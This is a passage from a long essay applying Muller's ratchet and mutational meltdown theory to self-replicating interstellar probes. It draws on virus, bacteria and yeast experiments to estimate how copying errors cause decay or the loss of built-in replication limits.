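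Some selection would remain at the front. If one part of the front carried fewer errors and advanced faster than the parts beside it, it would gradually spread sideways and settle new stars that they would otherwise have reached. Less damaged probes from behind could also overtake a front that had slowed enough. The 600-light-year calculation leaves out both effects, so it is best read as the distance at which the last flawless founders would disappear without selection.

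Travel time weakens this kind of selection. With Kowald's starting figures, copying takes half of each 1,000-year hop, so an error that makes copying 1% slower slows the front by only 0.5%. An error that wastes raw material but adds no time would not slow the front.

### What engineers would have to measure

The most useful measurement would be U, because its plausible values range from one harmful error in ten copies to one in ten million. Engineers could first measure how often altered blueprints pass every check, separately for copying and for long exposure to radiation. They would then need to find what share of those alterations harm the probe but leave it able to reproduce. If U were near 10⁻⁷, the other quantities would have little effect on decay.

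If U were nearer 0.1, engineers would also need to know how much each error reduces fitness. An average would not be enough, because a million competing probes could resist the buildup of errors that reduce fitness by 2% but not of errors that reduce it by 1%. Engineers could insert random errors into a blueprint and record how much each one changed the time, fuel and materials a simulated probe needed, rather than only whether the probe passed a test.

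Measuring fitness directly would be much harder. In the earlier example, each probe launches four daughters, each with a one-in-three chance of working. Engineers would have to follow about 40,000 altered probes and 40,000 sound ones for a 1% difference in the number of working descendants to be even twice its standard error. More realistically, they would measure small losses in each component and calculate the combined effect.

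The remaining quantities depend on how the expansion is planned. Its designers could choose the length of the hops, which determines the copying depth, and estimate how many probes would be close enough to compete for the same star. They would also have to decide whether probes should ever restore their blueprints from an archive, since a successful restoration would reset the count of errors. Without restoration, the ratchet would practically never click in a population of a million competing probes with U = 0.01 and s = 0.01, while an isolated line with the same error rate would collect 200 errors in 20,000 copyings.

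## Whether accumulated damage ends in extinction

A probe with 200 harmful errors may be close to failure or hardly affected, depending on how much each error reduces its fitness and how many descendants it can lose and still replace itself. Haigh's model of the ratchet can't show whether the damage ends in extinction, because it resets the population to N members in every generation. Fitness falls forever in that model, but the population never dies out. Lynch and Gabriel (1990), in *Mutation Load and the Survival of Small Populations*, dropped this assumption and let the number of survivors depend on how damaged the population was.

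### How many errors a lineage can carry

Let R₀ be the average number of working descendants that an error-free probe leaves when there is room for all of them. If each error lowers this number by a fraction s, a probe with k errors leaves

R₀(1 − s)ᵏ

descendants, and a population of such probes shrinks once this falls below one. With R₀ = 2 and s = 0.01, that takes about 69 errors, because 2 × 0.99⁶⁹ is almost exactly 1. The general formula for the threshold is

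k = ln R₀ / |ln(1 − s)|

*The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates* (Lansch‐Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues, 2022) applies this threshold to viruses treated with drugs that cause mutations. *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet* applies it to the Amazon molly, an all-female fish.

The number of errors a probe can carry grows only with the logarithm of R₀. Each doubling of R₀ raises the limit by 69 errors, so a probe that leaves ten working descendants can carry about 229, only 3.3 times as many as one that leaves two.

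### From slow loss to collapse

Lynch and colleagues described three phases on the way to extinction. Suppose the million competing probes with U = 0.1 and s = 0.01 also have R₀ = 2. The probes start the first phase identical, so selection initially has no differences to act on. Errors build up quickly for a few hundred generations, until the average probe carries about ten.

In the second phase, the ratchet clicks about once every 380 generations, and each click adds one error to the average. Even damaged parents build more daughters than there are places for, so the population stays at a million and counting the probes would not reveal the damage. After about 59 clicks, or 22,000 generations, the average probe carries 69 errors and no longer replaces itself.

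The population then starts to shrink, and the meltdown begins. As selection weakens, errors soon accumulate at nearly the full rate U. Lansch‐Justen and colleagues simplify this phase by ignoring selection and treating every individual as average. After t generations of decline, the number left is

N(1 − s)^(Ut(t − 1)/2)

Of the million probes, about 46% would remain after 40 generations and 3% after 83, and the last would disappear after about 166. The real collapse would take somewhat longer, because selection would still remove some errors while the population was large. If each generation takes 1,000 years, as in Kowald's starting figures, hidden damage would accumulate for 22 million years before a collapse lasting perhaps 200,000 years.

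A population that needed 20,000 copyings to cross the galaxy would therefore finish before its numbers began to fall, even though it had been accumulating errors throughout. Isolated founders would reach 69 errors after only 690 copyings.

Small populations can die out before they reach the threshold. In one of Lynch and Gabriel's simulations, the environment had room for 32 newborns, each new individual had 0.6 new errors on average, and each error lowered survival by 2.5%. A single survivor could refill the population. Extinctions began when average survival fell below 25%, and nearly all the populations were gone 150 generations later. The survivors could still have more than replaced the dead, but eventually all 32 newborns died in the same generation. If each newborn has a 10% chance of surviving, there is about a 3% chance per generation that all 32 die.

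How much longer a larger population survives depends on the error rate. With one new error per individual, Lynch and colleagues found that raising the population from 32 to 2,048 lengthened its survival by only about half. When the number of new errors per individual (U) is below 0.1, they expect survival time to grow in proportion to population size.

Loss of fitness may accelerate only mildly during a meltdown. *The Interaction between Selection, Demography and Selfing*, a model of populations that can fertilise themselves, found only a weak acceleration on the way to extinction, and none when recombination was rare. Probes could die out without a strong feedback loop, because a steady decline is enough if they can't replace themselves even with unoccupied stars all around them.

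### Populations with nothing to spare

Olofsson, Chipkin and colleagues (2023), in *Mutational meltdown in asexual populations doomed to extinction*, analysed populations in which even error-free individuals only replace themselves on average. In their model, an error-free individual either splits in two or dies, with equal probability. Each descendant has a probability u of acquiring a harmful error, so an error-free individual leaves an average of only 1 − u error-free descendants. The error-free class therefore shrinks on average in every generation, however harmful the errors are.

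Olofsson and colleagues collected 36 estimates of mutation rates and effects from 16 species and used the median values, u = 0.02 and s = 0.07. With these values, a population that starts with 1,000 error-free members lasts 215 generations on average. The first click, when the last error-free member is lost, comes at about generation 209, so the population dies out almost immediately afterwards, without the long series of clicks in Lynch and colleagues' second phase.

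Starting with ten times as many members would add only about 115 generations. The error rate, u, has a much larger effect. Cutting u from 0.25 to 0.0025 makes the population last 27 times as long, while cutting s from 1 to 0.01 makes it last only 36% longer.

Probes that can more than replace themselves, and have room to do so, are in a different position. If new errors follow a Poisson distribution, an error-free probe leaves an average of R₀e^(−U) error-free descendants. This average is above one when U is less than ln R₀, which is 0.69 for R₀ = 2 and 0.29 for the growing population with R₀ = 1.33. *Analytical results on the Muller's ratchet effect in growing populations* (2009) uses the same kind of branching mathematics. A probe lineage could still end up in Olofsson and colleagues' situation if it moved into a region with so few usable asteroids that even error-free probes barely replaced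 themselves.

### Fitness loss and extinction in the laboratory

Experiments have shown loss of fitness much more often than extinction. *Fitness of RNA virus decreased by Muller's ratchet* (Chao 1990) reports such a loss in φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. Chao grew single viruses into separate plaques, the clear spots where a virus has killed the bacteria on a plate, and started each new round from one plaque. Andersson and Hughes (1996), in *Muller's ratchet decreases fitness of a DNA-based microbe*, did much the same with single cells of *Salmonella*.

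In *Mutational meltdown in laboratory yeast populations*, Zeyl and colleagues (2001) designed their experiment so that a population could shrink. Every day they moved a fixed fraction of each yeast culture into fresh food, so a culture that had grown poorly passed on fewer cells, as the theory of meltdown requires. Half of their populations had a mutation rate about 100 times normal.

| Experiment | Lines | Bottleneck | Duration | Result |
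| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chao, virus φ6 | 20 | One virus | 40 rounds, about 200 generations | Average fitness fell by 22% |
| Andersson and Hughes, *Salmonella* | 444 | One cell | About 1,700 generations | About 1% of lines grew clearly more slowly |
| Zeyl and colleagues, normal yeast | 12 | Effective size about 250 | 175 transfers, about 2,900 generations | Average fitness rose, no extinctions |
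| Zeyl and colleagues, yeast with a high mutation rate | 12 | Effective size about 250 | 175 transfers, about 2,900 generations | Two populations died out |

The virus and *Salmonella* results are evidence of damage in lines that were still alive, and the experiments are poor tests of extinction. An experimenter who picks a plaque is choosing a virus that can make one, and Novella (2016) points out that this method never samples variants of extremely low fitness. Each chosen virus or cell also gets a fresh supply of hosts or food, so a line that reproduces at half its original rate can continue for as long as the experimenter keeps transferring it.

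One of the two yeast extinctions is the best direct evidence for meltdown. The population died out just after a large drop in fitness. When Zeyl and colleagues restarted it from frozen samples, populations from a sample taken after the drop died out again, while those from an earlier sample survived. This largely rules out a contaminated flask or a bad batch of food as the cause. But 10 of the 12 populations with the high mutation rate survived to the end of the experiment, and those with the normal mutation rate improved.

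Olofsson and colleagues describe a similar result with influenza, where extinction also followed a deliberate increase in the error rate. Bank and colleagues exposed two populations of the virus to rising doses of favipiravir, a drug that causes mutations, and both accumulated mutations rapidly and died out.

Single-celled organisms called ciliates die out more readily. Takagi and Yoshida grew *Paramecium* in groups of one, three, six or 15 parallel lines, and replaced any line that stopped dividing with a cell from a sister line. The groups lasted for averages of 142, 238, 303 and 386 divisions respectively. A steady loss of 0.1–0.2% of fitness per division would explain these lifespans, and Lynch and Gabriel, who reanalysed the experiment, preferred this explanation to a built-in lifespan.

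However, the loss may have a cause specific to ciliates. *Mutation accumulation in Tetrahymena* reports 1.25 extinctions per bottleneck in another ciliate, compared with 0.01 and 0.06 in earlier experiments with yeast and bacteria. It attributes the difference mainly to the way the cell's working nucleus divides, which can leave a daughter with too many or too few copies of a chromosome. A probe would have a comparable problem if it sometimes failed to pass on a large section of its blueprint, but that error would be much easier to detect than a single wrong digit.

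### How damaged populations recover

Most of these models assume that errors only do harm. In organisms, many different mutations may compensate for a harmful one. If one mutation makes an animal too large, a mutation in any other gene that affects size might make it smaller again. Lynch and Gabriel found that populations lasted much longer when mutations varied widely in their effects and some were slightly helpful.

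Poon and Otto (2000), in *Compensating for Our Load of Mutations*, put a number on the benefit. They described an organism by n traits, each with a best value, and let every mutation shift the traits in a random direction. A population far from the optimum then has many ways to get closer. In their model, fitness settles at a level below the maximum by a fraction of about

n / (n + 2N)

where N is the effective population size. For a machine with 100 such traits, the loss would be about 5% among 1,000 competitors and 83% among ten. If R₀ = 2, the population can afford to lose half its fitness, so it would survive with more than about 50 competitors. With R₀ = 1.33 it would need about 150. A founder with no competitors would still be lost.

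*Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations* (Silander and colleagues, 2007) reports such a levelling-off in φX174, another virus of bacteria, in populations kept so small that drift overwhelmed selection. Fitness declined only to a plateau, mainly because beneficial mutations became much more common as it fell. Experiments with other viruses are consistent with this. Unfit populations gained fitness when five clones founded each new round, while very fit ones needed 30 just to maintain theirs.

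The fitness of Chao's viruses kept declining, so compensatory mutations were too weak to stop the ratchet over the range of fitness he observed. Fitness may not have fallen far enough for them to stop it. A plateau in fitness would prevent extinction only if each individual still left more than one surviving offspring on average. These experiments couldn't show whether that would happen because the experimenters supplied the hosts.

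Goyal and colleagues (2012), in work that first appeared as *Rare beneficial mutations can halt Muller's ratchet*, calculated what fraction of mutations must be beneficial for gains to balance losses. They found that this balance exists for any population size and mutation rate, and that a surprisingly small fraction is enough, even in small populations.

Mawass, Matheson and colleagues (2026), in *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations*, studied the same balance in sexual populations. With harmful mutations 100 times as common as beneficial ones, and an average benefit of 0.1%, a population needed about 3,700 members to maintain its fitness. Smaller populations lose fitness because more harmful mutations become permanent and fewer beneficial ones arise. The second effect, which Mawass and colleagues call mutational drought, was 85% as strong as the first.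 When slow environmental change also reduced the population's fitness by 10% every 6,000 generations or so, the critical size rose to about 4,700 and drought became the more important effect. They note that without any beneficial mutations, even large populations eventually melt down, since some harmful mutations are too mild for selection to remove.

Small populations may also end up with designs that are less vulnerable to drift. *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* (LaBar and Adami, 2017) describes experiments in Avida, a software world similar to Tierra. Programs that had evolved in small populations were less likely to suffer mildly harmful mutations than programs from large ones. LaBar and Adami concluded that this robustness was not an adaptation. A small population can't keep a design that mild errors easily degrade, so the design changes until most errors are either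 harmless or serious enough for selection to remove.

Schoenmeyr's *Finite genome size can halt Muller's ratchet* shows that the ratchet can also stop because a genome has a limited number of places where a harmful mutation can occur, provided selection is strong enough. This wouldn't save a probe, because if a billion-bit blueprint has 100 million places where an error does mild harm, the first 69 errors barely reduce the number that remain.

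### Long decay without extinction

The bacterium *Buchnera* has lived inside aphids for more than 150 million years. Aphid mothers pass only a small number of the bacteria to each of their young, so the bacteria go through a bottleneck every host generation and can almost never exchange genes with other lines. These conditions are nearly ideal for the ratchet. *Buchnera* has lost most of its free-living ancestors' genes, and its proteins have changed unusually fast, which the biologist Nancy Moran attributed to the ratchet in 1996. It also makes very large amounts of a protein that helps other proteins fold, which may partly make up for the damage.

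*Buchnera* survives in this state because its aphid host provides shelter and many of the substances it can no longer make, so losing the genes for them does little harm. Selection also acts on whole aphids. An aphid whose bacteria work badly leaves fewer young, so those bacteria tend to die out. In some aphids a fungus has taken over *Buchnera*'s role, so dependence on a host doesn't guarantee survival. The evidence is also biased, because any lineage that decayed completely isn't around to study.

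Lynch and colleagues suggested that mitochondria, the energy-producing structures in animal cells, have lasted about a billion years for a related reason. Mitochondria have lost much of their ability to repair DNA and have no spare copies of some essential genes, so a mutation tends to do serious damage. The host's line may lose the individual carrying the mutation, but it doesn't accumulate mild faults.

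The Amazon molly has no host, yet it too has survived longer than expected. *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet* finds that, for many realistic values of its mutation rate and population size, the fish should already be extinct. It may have survived through compensatory mutations, occasional DNA from related sexual species, or gene conversion, in which one copy of a gene overwrites another. The simple theory seems to predict extinction too readily when applied to real organisms.

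### Which rescues a probe would have

An interstellar probe has no host. A depot could do what the aphid does by supplying undamaged parts or destroying any lineage that worked badly, but someone would have to place and maintain one within reach of every star.

Compensation, in which new copying errors offset earlier damage, is more promising, but a checksum would block helpful errors as well as harmful ones. A perfect checksum would let no damage through, so there would be nothing to compensate for. A checksum that let through one altered copy in a million would filter compensatory errors just as strictly, and these are rarer to begin with, so the probes would always be short of helpful mutations.

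The machine must also tolerate change. Poon and Otto's organism can recover because a small change in one trait makes up for a small change in another. In a probe, a stronger pump might make up for a narrow pipe, but it is hard to see what random error would make up for a wrong instruction in a chip. A designer could add slack, adjustable parts and several ways to do each job, but such a design would be the opposite of Freitas and Merkle's fragile one, and it would let the machine evolve.

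A design flexible enough to be rescued by random errors could also be rescued by losing a limit that its builders wanted, because selection would favour that change as well as repairs. Suppose a population has decayed until its probes barely replace themselves, and its blueprint limits each probe to ten copies. A compensatory error that restores 1% of fitness has about a 2% chance of becoming established. An error that raises the limit to 20 copies might double the number of working descendants, which would give it about an 80% chance and offset 69 earlier errors of 1% each. Compensatory errors would have to occur 40 times as often as limit-raising errors to become established as often.

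Engineers could aim to prevent accumulated damage without relying on evolution by making probes fragile, so that every copying error is either harmless or fatal. This would be an extreme version of LaBar and Adami's robust programs. Fatal errors would steadily remove probes, but a growing population can withstand the losses as long as the average number of fatal errors per copy stays below ln R₀.

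Partly protecting probes from the effects of copying errors could make their lineage die out sooner. Lynch and colleagues found that when errors are severe, reducing their effect shortens the life of an asexual lineage unless the reduction is large enough to make them very mild. *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift*, a review, reports that at the most dangerous size of error, populations die out several orders of magnitude sooner. Backup equipment on a probe could have this effect, because a fault that would have killed the probe would instead delay it a little and be passed on to its descendants.

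A probe could also compensate deliberately. If its engine wasted fuel, it could measure the waste and adjust the valves without changing the blueprint. This wouldn't require evolution, but the faulty instructions would remain. Since they would no longer harm the probe, selection wouldn't remove them, and they would build up at the full rate U. Thousands of generations later, an error in the adjustment system could make them all harmful at once. Deliberate adjustment is therefore safest when the probe also reports or corrects the underlying fault.

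### What a test would have to measure

Nobody has a self-replicating machine to test, but experiments with programs that copy themselves could show how damage and compensation interact. They would need to measure the absolute number of working descendants. Many experiments measure relative fitness, which shows whether one line outgrows another but not whether either can sustain itself. The population must also be free to shrink, because software that automatically fills every empty place, as Haigh's model does, can never show an extinction.

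Lynch and Gabriel recommend starting more than 100 lines from a single parent and continuing each one through one randomly chosen offspring per generation. If W is the fraction of lines that survive each generation, ln W should fall by about U × s per generation. With U = 0.1 and s = 0.01, W would fall by about 10% over 100 generations. They also suggest running undamaged controls alongside, so that a change in conditions isn't mistaken for genetic decline. Designers of a probe test could keep the original program as the control.

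That experiment gives only the product of U and s, and a few serious errors can give the same product as many mild ones. Testers would also need to read each blueprint and measure the errors separately. They should repeat this at several levels of damage, because the virus experiments suggest that helpful changes become more common as fitness falls. If the same happened in probe software, a forecast based on an undamaged program would be too pessimistic.

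A second set of populations, of several sizes, should compete for limited space until they die out or their fitness levels off. Whenever one dies out, the testers could restart it from saved copies, as Zeyl and colleagues did with yeast, to see whether inherited damage was the cause. Every program should also carry a limit on its own copying. If some populations recover, the testers could check whether they did so by making up for their faults or by breaking the limit.

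Software would be a weak guide to the physical parts of a probe. A program can copy itself millions of times in a day, but its errors don't produce brittle welds or furnaces that run too cool. To study those faults, engineers would have to build parts from deliberately altered instructions and measure how much each alteration increased the time and material needed and reduced reliability. They would also need to test pairs and larger groups of alterations. If ten faults that each cause a 1% loss together cause a 40% loss, the lineage would fail long before it reached 69 errors.

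## Whether losing a limit is itself a form of breakdown

A limit on copying is one of a probe's functions, and random damage can disable it just as it can disable a pump. An engineer who inspected an escape variant would therefore list its limit among the broken parts. Decay and runaway can both result from such damage, even though errors make probes worse at copying themselves in the first case and better at it in the second.

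A fault that breaks a probe's pump tends to become rarer because the probe leaves fewer working descendants, while a fault that breaks a limit may spread because the probe leaves more. Decay and runaway could therefore come from the same source of errors, and one lineage could go through both.

### Fitness and usefulness

An error can change a probe's fitness, and it can change how well the probe does the job its builders had in mind. These two effects can go in opposite directions:

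| Error in the blueprint | Working descendants | Usefulness to the builders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The engine wastes fuel | Fewer | Lower |
| The factory no longer builds the telescope | More | Lower |
| The limit on copies stops working | More, if there is room | Lower |
| The limit drops from ten copies to eight | Fewer | About the same |
| The furnace gets more metal from the same ore | More | Higher |

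Selection responds only to how many descendants a probe leaves. It works against probes with wasteful engines or stricter limits, and it spreads designs with a missing telescope or a broken limit as readily as those with a better furnace.

A limit on copies exists to stop a probe from leaving as many descendants as it could, so a limit that works lowers the probe's fitness wherever there is room for more probes. A telescope also lowers fitness, but only because it takes time and metal to build, and a designer could reduce both.

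### An RNA that lost most of its genes

*An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman, 1967) shows how far fitness and original function can diverge. The experiment used Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria and stores its genes in RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Inside a bacterium, this RNA has to carry the instructions for the virus's coat and for part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. In the test tube, the experimenters supplied the enzyme and the chemical building blocks, and no coat was needed, so the RNA only had to remain a molecule that the enzyme would copy.

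They let the RNA multiply for 20 minutes, moved about a twelfth of the mixture into a fresh tube, and repeated this 74 times. After the first 13 reactions they shortened the reaction time in stages, eventually to five minutes, so that the molecules that finished copying first were most likely to reach the next tube.

The RNA stopped producing infectious copies after the fourth transfer. By the 74th, it had lost 83% of its length. The shortened molecule took up building blocks 2.6 times as fast as the original and needed only 17% as many per copy. It therefore produced new copies about 15 times as fast, which made it far fitter than its ancestor in the tube.

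A probe could not shed nearly as much as the RNA did. The RNA could lose the instructions for its copying enzyme because the experimenters kept supplying the enzyme, but a probe at an asteroid has to build its own chip factory. It could lose only what the next copy doesn't need, such as the telescope, the radio and the limits.

The advantage would also have a different source. Much of the RNA's gain came from being shorter, but a shorter blueprint would save a probe little time, since a computer can copy a billion bits in seconds and Kowald's probes need 500 years to build a daughter. Deleting part of the blueprint would help mainly because the probe would no longer have to build or obey what that part described. Bacteria are a closer parallel. *Copy-number changes in evolution*, a review of gene losses and duplications, cites experiments with *Methylobacterium* in which repeated gene loss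 was beneficial, though not because the genome was shorter.

### Broken genes that help bacteria

Biologists used to doubt that losing a gene could help an organism adapt. According to *The population genomics of adaptive loss of function*, theorists in the 1960s and 1970s often assumed that an organism with a non-working copy of a gene would die unless it had a spare. Gene sequencing later revealed many exceptions. For example, some people carry broken versions of the CCR5 gene, which make them less susceptible to HIV.

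In *Bacterial Adaptation through Loss of Function*, Hottes, Freddolino and colleagues (2013) looked systematically for such exceptions in *E. coli*. They combined seven sets of experiments, covering 144 growing conditions, in which researchers had disabled genes throughout the genome. In all but five conditions, there was at least one gene whose loss made the bacteria fitter.

One of those sets came from their own experiment, in which they grew about 500,000 different mutants for 20 generations with a single amino acid as food, which the normal strain uses poorly, and recorded which mutants became more common. They then deleted some of the genes this identified and measured growth directly. Deleting one gene, *lrp*, raised the growth rate by 82% on one amino acid and 72% on another. The bacteria already had the chemistry they needed to live on this food, but their own gene regulation kept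 them from using it well.

Among thousands of genes, it is easy to find one whose loss helps, but most losses don't. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues disrupted genes throughout the genome of another *E. coli* strain, the ancestor of a long-running evolution experiment. Fewer than one in 100 of the disruptions raised fitness by more than 3%. Yet more than half of the mutations that had spread early in that experiment were of kinds that normally disable a gene.

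Helpful losses are overrepresented because there are many ways to break a gene. Hottes and colleagues estimate conservatively that a bacterium loses any given gene about once in 100 million divisions, whereas a particular letter of its DNA changes about once in 10 billion. An improvement that needs one particular letter to change would therefore take about 100 times as long to appear as one that only needs a gene to be lost.

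The beneficial losses that Hottes and colleagues studied in bacteria were concentrated in genes for enzymes and regulators. A regulator controls when other genes are active, which makes it the nearest thing a bacterium has to a limit. But bacterial regulators exist because they helped earlier bacteria reproduce, and losing one usually helps only in unfamiliar conditions. Most of the beneficial losses in the study were neutral or harmful in other conditions. A limit on copies has never helped any probe reproduce in open territory, so losing it would help at almost every unoccupied star. Selection against the limit is therefore, if anything, stronger than the bacterial results suggest.

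Bacteria can also lose functions that kill them. Some carry toxin-antitoxin systems, which pair a poison with its antidote. When such a system sits on a plasmid, a small separate piece of DNA, it kills any daughter cell that fails to inherit the plasmid. *Dynamics and genetic diversification of Escherichia coli during experimental adaptation* reports several independent mutations in evolving bacteria next to toxin-antitoxin genes and interprets them as switching the systems off. The benefit to the bacteria was probably small, and the paper infers the loss from the position of the mutations. Still, a probe's self-destruct system would be exposed to the same kind of damage.

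### Genomes that decay while fitness rises

A population can lose information and gain fitness at the same time. In the evolution experiment just mentioned, researchers started 12 populations of *E. coli* from one ancestor and grew them on limited glucose for more than 50,000 generations. Six became mutators, meaning they lost part of their machinery for preventing mutations, which can raise the mutation rate 10- or even 100-fold.

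Couce, Caudwell and colleagues (2017), in *Mutator genomes decay, despite sustained fitness gains, in a long-term experiment*, examined the genetic changes in these six populations. If selection were weeding out harmful mutations, changes that damage proteins should be rare. Otherwise, the pattern should depend mainly on chemistry, because how easily a letter of DNA mutates depends on its neighbours.

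One study compared three groups of bacteria: two natural strains that separated more than 20 million years ago, mutators from six large populations, and mutators that experimenters had repeatedly regrown from single cells, where selection hardly acts. In the natural strains, the effect on proteins accounted for 87% of the variation that the statistical model explained. In the mutators from the large populations, chemistry accounted for 97% and all the signs of selection together for less than 3%, almost the same as in the single-cell lines. Yet fitness fell in the single-cell lines and kept rising in the large populations.

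This happens because these bacteria never exchange genes. When a very helpful mutation spreads, every other mutation in the same cell spreads with it, including mildly harmful ones. Biologists call this genetic draft. It can spread harmful mutations even in populations of millions, whereas genetic drift spreads them by luck in small populations.

A broken limit could do the same among probes. In the earlier population of a million competing probes, the average member carries ten harmful errors, each of which lowers fitness by 1%, and the best members carry none. Suppose a probe with 15 errors loses its limit and starts to build twice as many daughters. Its fitness is about 1.9 times the average, so unless its line dies out early by chance, its descendants will make up nearly the whole population within about 45 generations. Every probe then carries at least 15 errors. Muller's ratchet alone,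 at one click every 380 generations, would have taken about 5,700 generations to do that much damage.

The mutators also lost abilities they weren't using. *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* describes severe erosion even in large laboratory populations of mutators, whose performance declined in environments other than the one they were growing in. Selection can't preserve an ability that no longer affects survival. An escaped line of probes that had met only rocky asteroids for a thousand generations might lose its equipment for mining ice in the same way.

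Fitness gains don't always come at the expense of other abilities. *The Origins of Specialization* recounts that in the first 2,000 generations of the *E. coli* experiment, the populations improved in other environments more often than they got worse. A test of one early strain on many foods found 171 relative gains and only 32 losses. One reason is that a cell living on glucose still has to make all its own components, so selection continued to protect most of its chemistry. Similarly, an escaped probe would probably keep good computers and engines because it needs them to reproduce, and the functions most at risk would be those that serve only the builders.

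### Gains and losses in one population

Cancer involves both kinds of change. *Loss-of-function mutations are main drivers of adaptations during short-term evolution* notes that tumours grow because cells have lost genes that suppress cancer. The cells also pick up other mutations that don't help them. In a 2014 model by McFarland and colleagues, rare mutations make tumour cells multiply faster, while much more common ones slow them down slightly. Which effect prevails depends on the size of the cell population.

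A rough calculation, simpler than their model, gives the reason. Suppose N probes compete, and each copy gains U harmful errors that each cost a fraction s of fitness, with s so small that selection hardly removes them. Fitness then falls by about Us per generation. Suppose each copy also gains V beneficial errors, each of which raises fitness by a fraction b. The population as a whole produces NV of these per generation. Each has about a 2b chance of surviving its first generations, so together they raise fitness by about 2NVb². Gains and losses balance when

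N = Us / (2Vb²)

With U = 0.1, s = 0.001, V = 0.00001 and b = 0.1, the balance point is 500 probes. A smaller population loses fitness, and if that makes it shrink, it falls further below the balance point. A larger population gains fitness, and if it grows, it produces beneficial errors even faster. The same design with the same error rates could therefore decay in a sparse region and keep gaining fitness in a crowded one.

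But probes have only so many limits to lose. After the last one fails, a lineage has to gain in some other way, while harmful errors keep occurring. The *E. coli* experiment shows a milder version of this. In a more sensitive test, Couce, Limdi and colleagues found that 6.8% of disruptions were beneficial in the ancestor but only 3.2% in one population after 15,000 generations, while the harmful share stayed at about 20%.

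Losing a limit would therefore delay decay without preventing it. Doubling the number of working descendants lets a lineage carry another 69 errors of 1% each. At one click every 380 generations, those errors would take about 26,000 generations to accumulate. If each generation lasts 1,000 years, the escaped probes would have another 26 million years to spread.

One escaped lineage, canine transmissible venereal tumour, has already lasted for thousands of years. It is a cancer that spreads between dogs when living tumour cells move from one animal to another, usually during mating. All these tumours descend from the cells of a single dog. Baez-Ortega and colleagues traced the tumour's history in 2019 by sequencing samples from many countries. They concluded that it had accumulated mutations mostly through random drift, with little sign that selection was removing harmful ones.

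This dog tumour lineage escaped the controls on cell division and has been collecting damage ever since, yet it still spreads. This doesn't show that an escaped probe would last as long. The tumour lives on dogs, which feed it and carry it to new hosts, and any similar lineage that died out from accumulated damage centuries ago would have left no samples to sequence.

### Counters that fail like cancer

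To prevent escape, a designer might give each probe a counter that runs out, like the DNA caps on the ends of human chromosomes. Ellery says these caps lose 50–200 letters at each division, until the cell stops dividing. The cells that produce eggs and sperm rebuild the caps with an enzyme called telomerase, but most other cells keep it switched off. Telomerase is active again in 85–90% of human tumours, and most of the rest lengthen their chromosome ends by copying DNA from one chromosome to another.

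Every cell already carries a mechanism for resetting the counter, and a fault in the mechanism's controls is enough to turn it on. Tumours therefore don't have to evolve a new one.

Ellery's version for machines is a row of blank magnetic memory cells attached to the blueprint. Before each round of copying, the parent physically removes one cell from the row, and its daughters get rows of the same reduced length. When the row is gone, copying stops. Ellery prefers a physical row to a number in software because it is harder to corrupt. With 13 cells and two daughters per round, the population triples 13 times and stops at about 1.6 million. (He chose magnetic memory of a 1960s type because radiation rarely disturbs it. At the density he gives, a billion-bit blueprint would fill about 1,000 cubic metres.)

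The row alone is reliable when each parent builds one daughter per round. To build two daughters with equal rows, the parent needs a second counter to stop it after the second daughter. If that counter sticks, the parent can keep building daughters without removing any more cells. Ellery calls this exactly analogous to cancer.

He would back up the counters with a computer virus, stored in the machine's memory, that would run if the machine began a third daughter. His first idea was for the virus to set every connection in the machine's neural networks to zero. But thin metal whiskers sometimes grow on circuits, and they might rejoin the severed connections. He therefore suggests that the virus retrain the networks to output only their own settings, which would leave the machine unable to copy itself.

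Ellery concludes that machines need several layers of protection, but selection doesn't remove damage to a layer that is dormant. While the counters work, the virus never runs, so a probe with a damaged virus leaves as many descendants as any other. The damage can remain hidden until a counter fails.

### Decay and escape at three error rates

Error rates affect decay and escape differently, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a blueprint has 10⁹ bits, and every error that gets past the checks either harms the probe or disables a limit. Suppose also that 10⁴ of the bits only describe the limit, so an error in any of them disables it. The expansion makes 10¹¹ copies, and a lineage that crosses the galaxy goes through 20,000 successive copyings.

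The average number of errors in such a lineage is the error rate per bit × 10⁹ × 20,000. The expected number of escapes is the error rate × 10⁴ × 10¹¹:

| Uncorrected errors per bit, per copy | Errors in a full lineage | Expected escapes, ignoring earlier decay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 200 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.02 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00002 | 0.001 |

At the middle rate, 98% of full lineages would reach the far side of the galaxy without an error, so decay would be negligible, but the chance of at least one escape would still be about 63%. A builder who tested one line of probes through 20,000 copyings would almost certainly see no errors and could easily conclude that the design was safe.

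The numbers differ because decay depends on how many times a single line has been copied, while escape depends on the total number of copies across all lines. The expansion makes five million times as many copies in total as any one line goes through. This more than offsets the small size of the limit's description, which is a hundred-thousandth of the blueprint.

Longer hops would therefore reduce the errors a lineage accumulates but would not prevent escapes. With only 24 successive copyings, a lineage would collect 0.24 errors even at the highest rate in the table, but the expansion would still produce 10,000 escapes.

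At that highest rate, if an undamaged probe leaves two working descendants and each error reduces that number by 1%, an isolated lineage would stop replacing itself after 6,900 copyings, about a third of the way across the galaxy. The total of 10,000 escapes would then be too high, because many of the copies would never be made. But even if decay stopped the expansion after 1% of its copies, about 100 escapes would already have occurred.

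A probe would probably lose its limit long before decay had much effect. One copy in ten million would lose its limit, and with stars five light-years apart, ten million of them lie within about 670 light-years of home. Probes at that distance have gone through about 134 rounds of copying and carry an average of 1.3 errors. So poor copying offers little protection against runaway, unless it is bad enough to stop the expansion close to home.

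These are counts of escape variants when they first appear, and some would die out by chance. The assumption that every error in the 10⁴ bits disables the limit is also pessimistic, since some errors would make it stricter. If only one in ten disabled it, the expected number of escapes at the middle error rate would fall from 1 to 0.1, still far above the 0.001 expected at the lowest rate.

### Several limits, or a limit tied to essential machinery

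Suppose each probe has two separate limits, each taking 10⁴ bits to describe, and either one is enough to prevent extra copies. If both have to fail in the same copy for the probe to escape, the chance of escape is the square of the chance that one fails. At the highest error rate, that is 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁷, or one in 100 trillion.

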